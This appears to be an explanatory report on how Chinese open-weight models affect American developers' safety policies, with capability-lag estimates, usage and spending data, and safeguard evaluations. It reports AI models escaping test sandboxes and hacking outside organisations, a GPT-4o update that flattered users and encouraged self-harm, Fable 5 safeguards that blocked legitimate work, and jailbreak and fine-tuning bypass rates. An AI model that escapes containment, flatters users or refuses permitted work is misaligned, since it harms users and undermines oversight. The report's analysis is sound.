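# How open-weight AI models from outside the United States affect the safety policies of frontier developers

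## What are open-weight models, and how could they affect another company's safety rules?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. Developers set the weights through training, in which a program processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights until the model's outputs are good. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. After training a model, a company can keep the weights on its own servers and let people send requests through a website or a programming interface (an API), or it can put the weights online for anyone to download.

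A closed model is one that users can reach only through a service its developer controls. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the American frontier developers (companies that build models at or near the highest capability of the day), keep their most powerful models closed. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so that other people can run and modify it without permission. Journalists often call these models "open source", but the term is imprecise because most releases leave out the training data and the rest of the training pipeline (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a scale of openness that runs from models a company keeps entirely to itself to releases that include weights, data and code with no limits on use. The most important distinction on that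 scale for control is whether outsiders can download the weights.

Most of the prominent open-weight developers outside the United States are Chinese: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI, which makes GLM), Alibaba (Qwen) and Xiaomi. Mistral, in France, is the best-known European developer. American companies, including OpenAI and Meta, also publish weights, although public debate sometimes treats "open-weight" and "foreign" as the same thing.

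### What a developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has over three million downloads a month and which OpenAI cannot recall. OpenAI could ask hosting websites to remove the file, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that halting downloads can still slow a model's spread, but every existing copy would keep working. Some releases avoid central hosts from the start. Mistral distributed its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that was designed so that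 no single party can control it, according to NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy.

Open-weight models are also harder to update. A company that hosts a closed model can fix a fault for all its users at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version, which users may not adopt.

The operator of a closed service can also see what people ask, look for patterns of abuse, check who its customers are and close accounts. Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot see what that person does with them.

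Releasing a model's weights affects some safeguards more than others. A safeguard is any measure that limits harm from a model, and developers of closed models usually combine several. They train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor use, restrict access, and add a safety classifier, a separate program that checks requests and answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Because the classifier is separate, people running the model on their own machines can leave it off. Trained refusal is stored in the weights, so it remains after the download, but a user can remove it through further training, known as fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, and that the realistic aim is to make removal laborious.

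The contrast between open-weight and closed models is easy to exaggerate. People trick closed models into answering forbidden requests, and where a developer lets customers fine-tune a closed model, they can use that service to get around the safeguards. The largest open-weight models, meanwhile, need expensive hardware. Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of frontier open-weight models is for now mainly limited to well-resourced actors, though they add that a skilled team can strip the safeguards once and republish the result for everyone else. A developer can also give up control in stages. Z.ai kept control of GLM-5.3 until it published the weights, first letting vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings and then offering wider access through an API.

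### Two kinds of safety policy

A safety policy is a developer's set of rules on safety, and the phrase covers two quite different things.

Some rules limit what people may do with a finished model. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed cybersecurity questions to an older model, as Soni and Singh reported for Reuters.

Other rules set conditions that the developer must meet before it trains or releases a model. In 2023, for example, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists commitments to halt development among the elements that recur in these policies.

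Competition affects use limits differently from rules about training and release. A customer who runs into a use limit in the middle of a task can take the task elsewhere the same afternoon. Hardly any customer notices a rule about when the company may train its next model, but the rule delays the developer, which fears being overtaken. A closed American competitor can cause this fear as readily as an open-weight Chinese one, so evidence that competition weakened a condition for release is not yet evidence about open weights. The same caution applies to competitor clauses, which make a commitment depend on what rival developers do. Fortune (2025) reported that under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Either kind of rival would seem to meet that condition.

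Pressure here means any reason for a developer to tighten or loosen its safety policy. Lost customers are the obvious source, but governments can also create pressure. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) describes the prospect that American developers face a speed limit set by their government while Chinese rivals do not, which would give the American developers an argument against the limit. Pressure can also lead to stricter rules. A developer that worries about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, has a reason to watch its users more closely. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic has committed to try to match a competitor's safeguards where these are more effective and cost about the same.

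A company can be under heavy pressure to loosen a safety rule and still keep it.

### The popular argument in five steps

Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models, used a Chinese model to investigate a break-in because closed American models had blocked the work. At the time, Soni and Singh reported fears that such restrictions would drive customers to Chinese rivals. Those fears are the first half of the longer argument below.

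1. Restrictions annoy legitimate users. A safeguard that cannot tell a defender from an attacker will block some honest requests, and each of these is a false positive. The step fails if false positives are rare or touch few people. It also fails if the developer offers good verified access, meaning fewer restrictions for users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

2. Annoyed users leave for open-weight models. They might instead rephrase the request, try another closed model or give up. The share of blocked users who carry on with another model is the displacement rate, and even a high rate can overstate the loss, since a person may use an open-weight model for the one blocked task and go on paying for everything else.

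3. Misusers leave too, so the restriction prevents no harm. For this to hold there must be an open-weight model good enough for the harmful task, and the misuser must be able to find it, run it and get past whatever safeguards it has. It will not hold during the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it.

4. The developer loses revenue. The people who leave may have paid very little, however, or new customers may replace them. Some buyers, a hospital for instance, may prefer a supplier with strict safeguards.

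5. The developer loosens its rules. It could also cut its prices, build a more accurate classifier, widen verified access or lobby for restrictions on its rivals. In some places the law may forbid it to loosen anything.

Any of the five steps could be false even if the others are true, so the whole argument is less likely to be true than any single step. Suppose each step has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8^5, or about one in three. The 80% figure is invented, but the probabilities multiply in the same way for any argument that needs every step to be true.

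The claims about annoyed users and lost revenue concern a restriction's effect on the developer's business, while the claim about misusers concerns whether the restriction prevents harm. A company could keep a rule that loses it a good deal of money because the rule prevents harm, or keep one that prevents nothing because it doesn't hurt the business. Showing both that a developer would loosen its rules and that this would do no damage therefore requires separate evidence for each. Usage figures in particular cannot establish whether misusers have moved to other models.

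The word "loosen" is also ambiguous. For this argument, a safeguard has loosened only if it stops less misuse than it did before. If a developer replaces a crude classifier with one that blocks fewer honest requests but just as many dangerous ones, customers will experience the change as a relaxation, though the protection is as strong as before. Shrenik Kothari, a financial analyst whom Soni and Singh quote, wants roughly this kind of change. He thinks American developers should move from one refusal rule for everybody to controlled access for different users, and should not abandon safety to win customers back.

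### Four hypotheses

The popular argument predicts one outcome, but the ways it could be wrong suggest others. Four hypotheses are worth testing. More than one could be true, since open-weight rivals might weaken one kind of safety rule and leave another unchanged.

Erosion is the hypothesis that open-weight rivals lead developers to loosen their safety policies. The best evidence for it would be a developer that weakens a safeguard or drops a commitment soon after a strong open-weight release, names that competition as the reason, and keeps its rules unchanged in areas where open-weight models are still poor. For example, if a developer loosened its rules on hacking but not on biological weapons, and open-weight models had caught up only in hacking, the pattern would be hard to explain another way. Evidence against erosion would include safeguards that stay the same or grow stricter as open-weight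 models catch up, or a loosening that began before those models mattered or was a response to a closed competitor.

The relief hypothesis is that legislators, customers, the public and a company's own staff have less reason to demand strict rules for closed models because the capability is available anyway. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, takes a similar view in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall). He argues that once capable models are free to download, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep those models from malicious actors elsewhere.

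Relief contains two claims that need separate tests. The first is that demand for safety requirements has fallen. Legislators or large customers dropping a requirement and citing open-weight models as the reason would support this claim, while requirements multiplying as open-weight models improved would count against it. The second is that demand *should* fall, which depends on marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what is already possible with other available tools. If misusers get the same help from an open-weight model, the marginal risk of an unrestricted closed model is small. If they get noticeably worse help, restricting the closed model still has some effect. Even a small marginal risk may not be enough to justify weaker requirements. NTIA, which uses the concept throughout its own analysis, warns that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another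 one, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that small increases in risk can each look acceptable but add up to a large one.

According to the shift hypothesis, people want as much protection as before but look for it elsewhere. They may turn to other measures, such as verified access or screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences, or to other actors, such as hosting platforms and open-weight developers. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, tells Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the permissions an AI agent receives. Tse and colleagues expect open weights to move the work of prevention back to the training stage and outwards to everyone who handles the model afterwards. The hypothesis would gain support if money, laws and technical standards moved towards these measures as open-weight models improved, especially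 if demands on closed models levelled off at the same time. If those demands rose just as fast, the new measures would be an addition rather than a shift. If accidents or ordinary crime would have led to the new measures anyway, open weights did not cause the shift.

The last possibility is that open-weight rivals have no measurable effect on developers' safety policies. Developers would then change their policies when their own models became more dangerous, when something went wrong or when a law required it, and they would do so about as often whether or not an open-weight rival was close behind. OpenAI's August 2026 decision to rewrite its main safety document may be an example. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the company's changes to the capabilities of one unreleased model and a security breach by another. A clear and repeated connection between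 open-weight releases and policy changes would refute this hypothesis.

The effect of open-weight models on other companies' safety rules is hard to test because all the frontier developers face the same open-weight rivals at the same time, which leaves no unaffected group to compare them with. The developers' stated reasons for changing their rules are also weak evidence. A company may describe a change as a technical improvement when it relaxed the rule to keep customers, or cite competition from China because it wants lighter regulation. A finding of no measurable effect could therefore mean that there is no effect, that the effect is small, or that the developers have not disclosed it.

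## How capable are the non-US open-weight models, and how well are they safeguarded?

The popular argument is based on the assumption that someone refused by a closed model can find an open-weight model that is nearly as good and much less strict. By late 2026, governments, research groups and rival companies had tested both parts of that assumption. The best Chinese models were roughly three to eight months behind the American frontier, depending on the model and the test. They had weak safeguards against hacking tasks, although at least one newer Chinese model refuses almost all harmful requests when people ask directly.

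### How researchers measure the lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models lagged behind the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It scores models with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single number. To convert scores into a lag, its researchers took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The time since that date was the day's lag.

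The estimated lag depends on what counts as "not significantly better". Because the index scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results. They used a generous test, counting an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they instead required the open-weight model to have the higher best-estimate score, the lag grew to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, is a borderline case. It scored 151.6, ahead of OpenAI's then eight-month-old GPT-5 (150.0) and behind Google's five-month-old Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). But the margins of error for Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly overlap, so the two may be equally good.

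The best closed model was on average 8 points ahead of the best open-weight model. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a gain that took OpenAI more than eight months. A four-month lag means that the best open-weight models match closed models from about four months earlier, but their developers may need longer than that to reach today's frontier.

The true lag could be longer than the estimate. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more for public benchmarks. Closed developers sometimes hold back their best models, so the index doesn't include them. The lag may also have changed, because GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out after the period Epoch studied.

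The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models itself, but only on cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro four to seven months behind the frontier. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, with five attempts per model at each. Some tasks would suit a data analyst with little security training, while others call for ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

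The seven-month figure comes from tests on simulated networks, which a model has to attack without human help. The main network represents a company with about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours for a human expert. GLM-5.2 got about as far on it as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek's model matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, a five-month lag, but did worse on the network attack than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of cyber capability. The estimate of four to seven months therefore understates DeepSeek's lag on long attacks.

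AISI is less confident in the network results because it has fewer tests of this kind and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't follow a long plan. The networks also have no active defenders. However, AISI did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated their capabilities.

AISI found that the gap on cyber tasks has narrowed from the six to ten months its internal tests had shown through most of 2025. Epoch AI found that the gap in general ability has, if anything, widened a little from its earlier estimate of three months on average for January 2023 to October 2025. Both findings could be right, because Chinese developers may have put particular effort into coding and security.

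### Why a single average can mislead

GLM-5.2 best illustrates how much the choice of test matters, because so many people have measured it. In July, the US government's testing body, the Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), finished its assessment and found GLM-5.2 similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks, and found a shorter lag. The table compares these results with AISI's. The lags in the CAISI rows are calculated from the models' release dates.

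| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model of similar ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Cyber ability (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

The longest lag is twice the shortest for the same model, and long tasks seem to account for part of the difference. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security research firm Irregular, found that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range overall as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, though less reliably. But it solved none of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios. It often finished the reconnaissance or an early break-in and then failed to complete the attack.

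A small difference in reliability can produce this pattern. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and cannot retry, it completes a 32-step attack about half the time (0.98^32 ≈ 0.52). At 95% per step, it succeeds about one time in five. Two models can therefore perform about equally on short tasks but differ widely on the complete attacks that would do the most damage.

The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* includes a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, on which open-weight models were about seven months behind. In October 2026, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 ranked first among open-weight models in cyber ability, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

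Experts disagree even within one subject. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, put the same GLM-5.3 only about four months behind (The Straits Times, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*). CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, the longest lag anyone reported for a leading Chinese model in 2026 (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

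The choice of benchmarks is part of the explanation. The newsletter Interconnects points out that CAISI includes its own private benchmark and scores another, ARC-AGI-2, differently from the public leaderboards, and that these choices greatly affect the total. It also criticizes both CAISI and Epoch AI for testing coding with a bare command line and a fixed budget, whereas developers train their models to work inside purpose-built coding tools. A model's ranking may therefore differ from what its users experience.

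None of the cyber figures carry over to biological or chemical weapons. AISI warns explicitly against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its tests.

### The leading models of 2026

DeepSeek published V4 Pro in April. It is the weakest of the prominent models on long attacks, and much of its appeal is its low price. GLM-5.2 came out in June, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

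It held that position on cyber tasks for about a month. Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to the investor Tunguz, on 16 July. CAISI and AISI tested it together before Moonshot released the weights later. GLM-5.2 had kept pace with Opus 4.6 through step 11 of AISI's 32-step network attack, then stalled. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, TechInformed reported, after the evaluators gave it initial access to the network.

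In the same evaluation, Kimi K3 scored well below the leading American models on ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench contains 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model must turn each flaw into a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control. In CAISI's published results, Kimi K3 scored 32%, which was better than GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder.

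Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. It had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) notes that this beat Anthropic's Fable 5. The Straits Times reported that, in tests by Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, while GLM-5.2 had completed none. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate Irregular assessment with somewhat different tests.

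Anthropic's own evaluation, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), appeared in September. It compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier and offered only to trusted cyber defenders. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. Both rates are far below Kimi K3's 32%, but Anthropic counted only complete exploits, while the benchmark also tracks partial progress.

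Anthropic sells a competing product and has an interest in showing that a rival's release is dangerous. But it has no obvious interest in showing that a free model nearly equals its own restricted model, Mythos Preview, so the capability figure is more believable than it might seem. Mythos Preview dates from April, so rough equality with it fits a lag of four or five months and does not mean that GLM-5.3 had reached the frontier.

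In a later test, researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. For six releases, the model worked backwards from the fixes to a working exploit. Attackers who can do this quickly could strike before users can update.

The leading open-weight models may be closer to the frontier on ordinary commercial work than on long attacks. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks that drove Anthropic's revenue growth. European developers play little part at the top, and the open-weight models that CAISI, AISI and Epoch AI singled out as leaders during 2026 were all Chinese.

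### Do the models refuse harmful requests?

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. It also warned about censorship. "Less restricted" is therefore too simple a description of Chinese models, since a model may avoid discussing politics but readily help with an attack.

Later tests focused on hacking and mostly found weak safeguards. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its July tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mainly when it involved reverse-engineering software, but complied when the testers tried again. CAISI called GLM-5.2's safeguards mixed. A separate evaluation, described in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the leading closed models on capability but far behind on safety.

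The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 helped with exploit development and offensive operations without refusing in the joint British and American test. The evaluators had switched off the American models' system safeguards to compare what the models could do, so the results do not show how much more often an American product would have refused the same tasks.

At Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This is the clearest published contrast, but it comes from a company comparing its own defences with a rival's. Anthropic knows its own safeguards well and may have spent years fixing the weaknesses it tested for, so attacks designed by someone else could have produced a narrower gap.

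Irregular's result supports the same conclusion, since GLM-5.3 refused none of the firm's offensive tasks. Anthropic, however, needed a technique to get past safeguards that Irregular never encountered. The most likely explanation is the wording of the requests. Z.ai told the journalists Baptista and Chen that it had designed the protections to distinguish harmful activity from legitimate work such as authorised security testing, and a benchmark task can easily look like authorised testing. If so, GLM-5.3 may refuse an openly criminal request but accept the same work when it looks professional.

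A November test of Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro found a similar divide. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), of the safety organisation FAR.AI, report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. A simple attack on its safeguards raised that figure to as much as 99.4%, so testing only direct requests would have made the model seem well protected.

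In early August, Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity firm, announced that Kimi K3 had escaped from a sandbox (an isolated testing environment) that AISI had developed. Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox* reported the firm's warning that hostile actors could use the model. The firm's founder, Yaron Singer, said in The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* that Kimi K3 lacked the guardrails to prevent this.

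Kimi K3's escape from its test environment is poor evidence that Chinese models are less safe than American ones. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also escaped test environments in the preceding weeks, and they then hacked outside organisations, which Kimi K3 did not try to do. Escaping is also a different failing from helping a criminal, because a model could refuse every harmful request and still take a forbidden shortcut to finish a task.

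### What happens after someone modifies the model

All these results are for models as their developers supplied them, with the trained refusals still in place. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3 and found that its refusals had weakened, though it could still do most of its normal work.

Whether an open-weight model initially refuses 5% or 95% of harmful requests makes little difference to someone determined to misuse it. Refusals matter more for people who use the model through an app or a hosting company and have neither the skill nor the desire to alter it. Better refusal training by Chinese developers could therefore prevent a good deal of casual misuse but do little to stop organised crime.

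Z.ai described other protections to Baptista and Chen, screening risky requests and monitoring the model's work, but these apply only when someone uses GLM-5.3 through a service that implements them.

### What Chinese developers do before a release

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to complete a security assessment and file with the regulator before launching a service that could influence public opinion. The rules cover services offered to the public inside China, so they affect chatbots there more directly than model weights downloaded abroad.

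Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3, the strongest precaution a Chinese developer took in 2026, was voluntary. The company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. One outside observer told Baptista and Chen that risk management for open-weight models in China was becoming more sophisticated. After the delay, Z.ai released the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Z.ai's precautions as temporary guardrails and contrasts them with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

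Two weeks is a short time to repair vulnerable software. The capability lag gave defenders much more time. While Mythos Preview was available only to Anthropic's partners, they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.ai objects to this kind of exclusive access, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers also need advanced defensive tools. Anthropic's researchers accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

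A Chinese developer could keep its best model closed, and Alibaba has withheld the weights of some of its Qwen models. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, and Qwen 3.6 Plus, from spring 2026, as available only through an API. But these were not the best models in China. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1 on Epoch's index, below the 151.6 of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. Moonshot and Z.ai, which had the stronger models, later published the weights of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

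## Why do users choose them?

OpenRouter is an online marketplace where developers can use hundreds of AI models from different companies. Since about the beginning of May 2026, Chinese models have processed more text there each week than American ones. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) counted 30 such weeks in a row as of 22 November. Users who explain their choice talk mostly about price. The run also began before June, when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, so the rankings are not proof that American restrictions are driving customers away.

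### What the usage figures measure

The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% in January to 33% in June, according to the newspaper Dawn. Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* reports that Chinese models processed about 58% of the tokens US companies used on OpenRouter in July, three times the share in mid-January. In August, seven of the ten most-used models were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla count that Hall cites.

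American labs can lose share without losing customers. In May, OpenRouter's customers used the top American labs' models about as much as the top Chinese labs' models, Hindustan Times reported. In June, use of the American models rose by two-thirds while use of the Chinese models tripled, so the American share of their combined use fell from half to about 36%. Weekly traffic on OpenRouter as a whole grew from 7.18 trillion to 210 trillion tokens in the year to November, so much of what Chinese models process there may be work that people had not previously given to any model.

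Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and a million tokens is about 750,000 English words. Token counts give the most weight to long, automated jobs. According to Dataconomy, AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks generate more than half of all output tokens on OpenRouter, and free promotions have inflated the count for at least one Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5.

Chinese models have a much smaller lead when usage is measured in requests instead of tokens. For the week of 5 to 11 October, Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* reported 86.74 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 18.97 trillion for American ones, a ratio of more than four to one. For the same week, Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) reported that Chinese models received 48% of requests, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together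 received 40.3%. The token totals may also cover only the highest-ranked models, since they add up to about 106 trillion of the marketplace's 172 trillion.

OpenRouter's data also leave out usage through the developers' own APIs, the big cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run on their own machines, as Yicai Global points out. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) estimates that OpenRouter carries 1–2% of the world's tokens, but gives no source. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), a study made with OpenRouter, reports that the marketplace serves more than five million developers and calls its traffic a representative cross-section. That description seems too generous, because people who sign up for a service whose purpose is to make switching easy are probably more willing to switch than a bank with a yearly contract.

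Even among open-weight models, the Chinese lead depends on how adoption is measured. *The ATOM Report* (2026) compares each model's adoption with a target for models of its size. Two American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, reached 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 fell well short of theirs.

### Where the money goes

The claim that restrictions cost American developers business depends more on revenue than on tokens. The best monthly figures come from Vercel, an American company whose AI Gateway sends requests from customers' applications to the models the customers choose. Vercel reported the data for May in *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend*, for June in *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* and for July in *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume,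 cost per token falls 13.6%* (all 2026). The open-weight columns below count four Chinese developers: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai.

| Month in 2026 | DeepSeek, share of tokens | Open-weight developers, share of tokens | Open-weight developers, share of spending | Anthropic, share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | under 1% | 11% | under 4% | 61% |
| May | 17% | not published | under 4% | 65% |
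| June | 22.6% | 29% | just under 4% | 61% |
| July | about 25% | 36% | 8.6% | 65% |

Open-weight developers tripled their share of usage on Vercel's gateway in three months, while Anthropic kept its share of spending despite complaints that the safeguards on its Fable 5 were too strict. In July, total spending on the gateway grew by 37%, and spending on Anthropic's models rose by almost half. Vercel values every request at the published list price, so these figures don't reflect any private discounts.

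July was nonetheless the first month in which users spent a noticeable amount of money on open-weight models. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 accounted for nearly all of the increase. The four largest American developers' combined share of spending on the gateway fell from 95% to 89%, and most of that loss was Google's. Anthropic avoided the loss, which would be surprising if strict safeguards were the main reason users left.

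Other sources show a similar split between use and revenue. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimates that open models handle about a third of AI usage but earn 4% of the revenue. In a survey of chief information officers by the venture capital firm a16z (*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*), 78% said their companies used OpenAI's models in production and 44% said they used Anthropic's.

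In May 2026, the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Half used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% used only closed ones. Of those who used open models, 51% had put them into production, compared with 63% of those who used closed models. Shrivastava (2026) reports in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* that businesses still favour closed systems because deployment, support and governance are harder with open ones.

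### The reasons users give

Cost and privacy are the top two reasons developers give for choosing a model, according to Mozilla, which commissioned the SlashData survey. In October, DeepSeek charged as little as 15 cents per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $2 for GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic $4 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Dong-A Ilbo.

Prices per token can be misleading, because one model may need far more tokens than another to finish the same task. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, instead measures the cost of completing a task. In July the average was $0.04 for DeepSeek's most capable model, $0.95 for Kimi K3 and $2.75 for Fable 5, Hindustan Times reported. Open weights also help to keep prices down, because any cloud company can sell access to a published model. One was offering DeepSeek's V4 Flash for $0.18 per million tokens when DeepSeek charged $0.28.

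In July, buyers of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 paid more than eleven times DeepSeek's rate per token, so price alone does not explain their choice. Vercel thinks customers first decide how good a model a task requires, then look for a low price among the models that are good enough. This explanation suits the business of Vercel, which sells a service for dividing work among models, but it fits the data well. In coding, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of July's tokens, while Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the spending.

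Privacy is a good reason to run an open-weight model on one's own hardware, but it doesn't explain the traffic in Vercel's table well. Those shares count models that the four Chinese developers serve themselves, so customers were apparently sending their data to those developers.

Safety rules can also raise privacy concerns. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attacks on the model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said this policy had real drawbacks with customers. A company that switched to an open-weight model over data retention would cite privacy in a survey, even though it left because of a safety measure.

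There is less evidence that users choose open-weight models because they can customise them. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists the ability to inspect, modify and control a model among the attractions of open weights, but the organisation exists to promote open source, and it also attributes much of their growth to cost. "Modify" could also cover very different uses, such as a hospital training a model on medical records or someone removing a model's refusals.

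Users cited reliable access more often after the events of June. Oren Michels, who runs the company Barndoor AI, told Dawn that a product built on one frontier model is much less reliable if that model can suddenly disappear. Haitham Mengad of Stems Labs, a music start-up, said the withdrawal of Fable 5 was a powerful moment for seeing open source as an alternative. Some well-known users had switched to open-weight models earlier. In February, TBPN Digest reported that David Heinemeier Hansson, founder of the software company 37signals, had made Moonshot's Kimi K2 his everyday model for production work.

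Open-weight models are not perfectly dependable either. Hindustan Times reported that the Chinese government was considering limits on foreigners' access to Chinese companies' technology, possibly including downloads. If it imposed them, users abroad might never receive a successor to the model they had downloaded.

Safety restrictions hardly appear among these reasons. Refusals are not among Mozilla's top two reasons or on the Open Source Initiative's list, and neither Michels nor Mengad complained about them to Dawn. The clearest complaints come from security work. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study attack techniques have much more trouble getting special access to closed models than those who study defence, and that open models give them another option. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad.

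General surveys would probably miss a small group of developers who changed models because of refusals. If one developer in fifty did so, refusals would not appear among the top reasons for switching, but they could still matter a great deal to security firms. It is safer to conclude that refusals explain little of the overall growth than that they cause no one to switch.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

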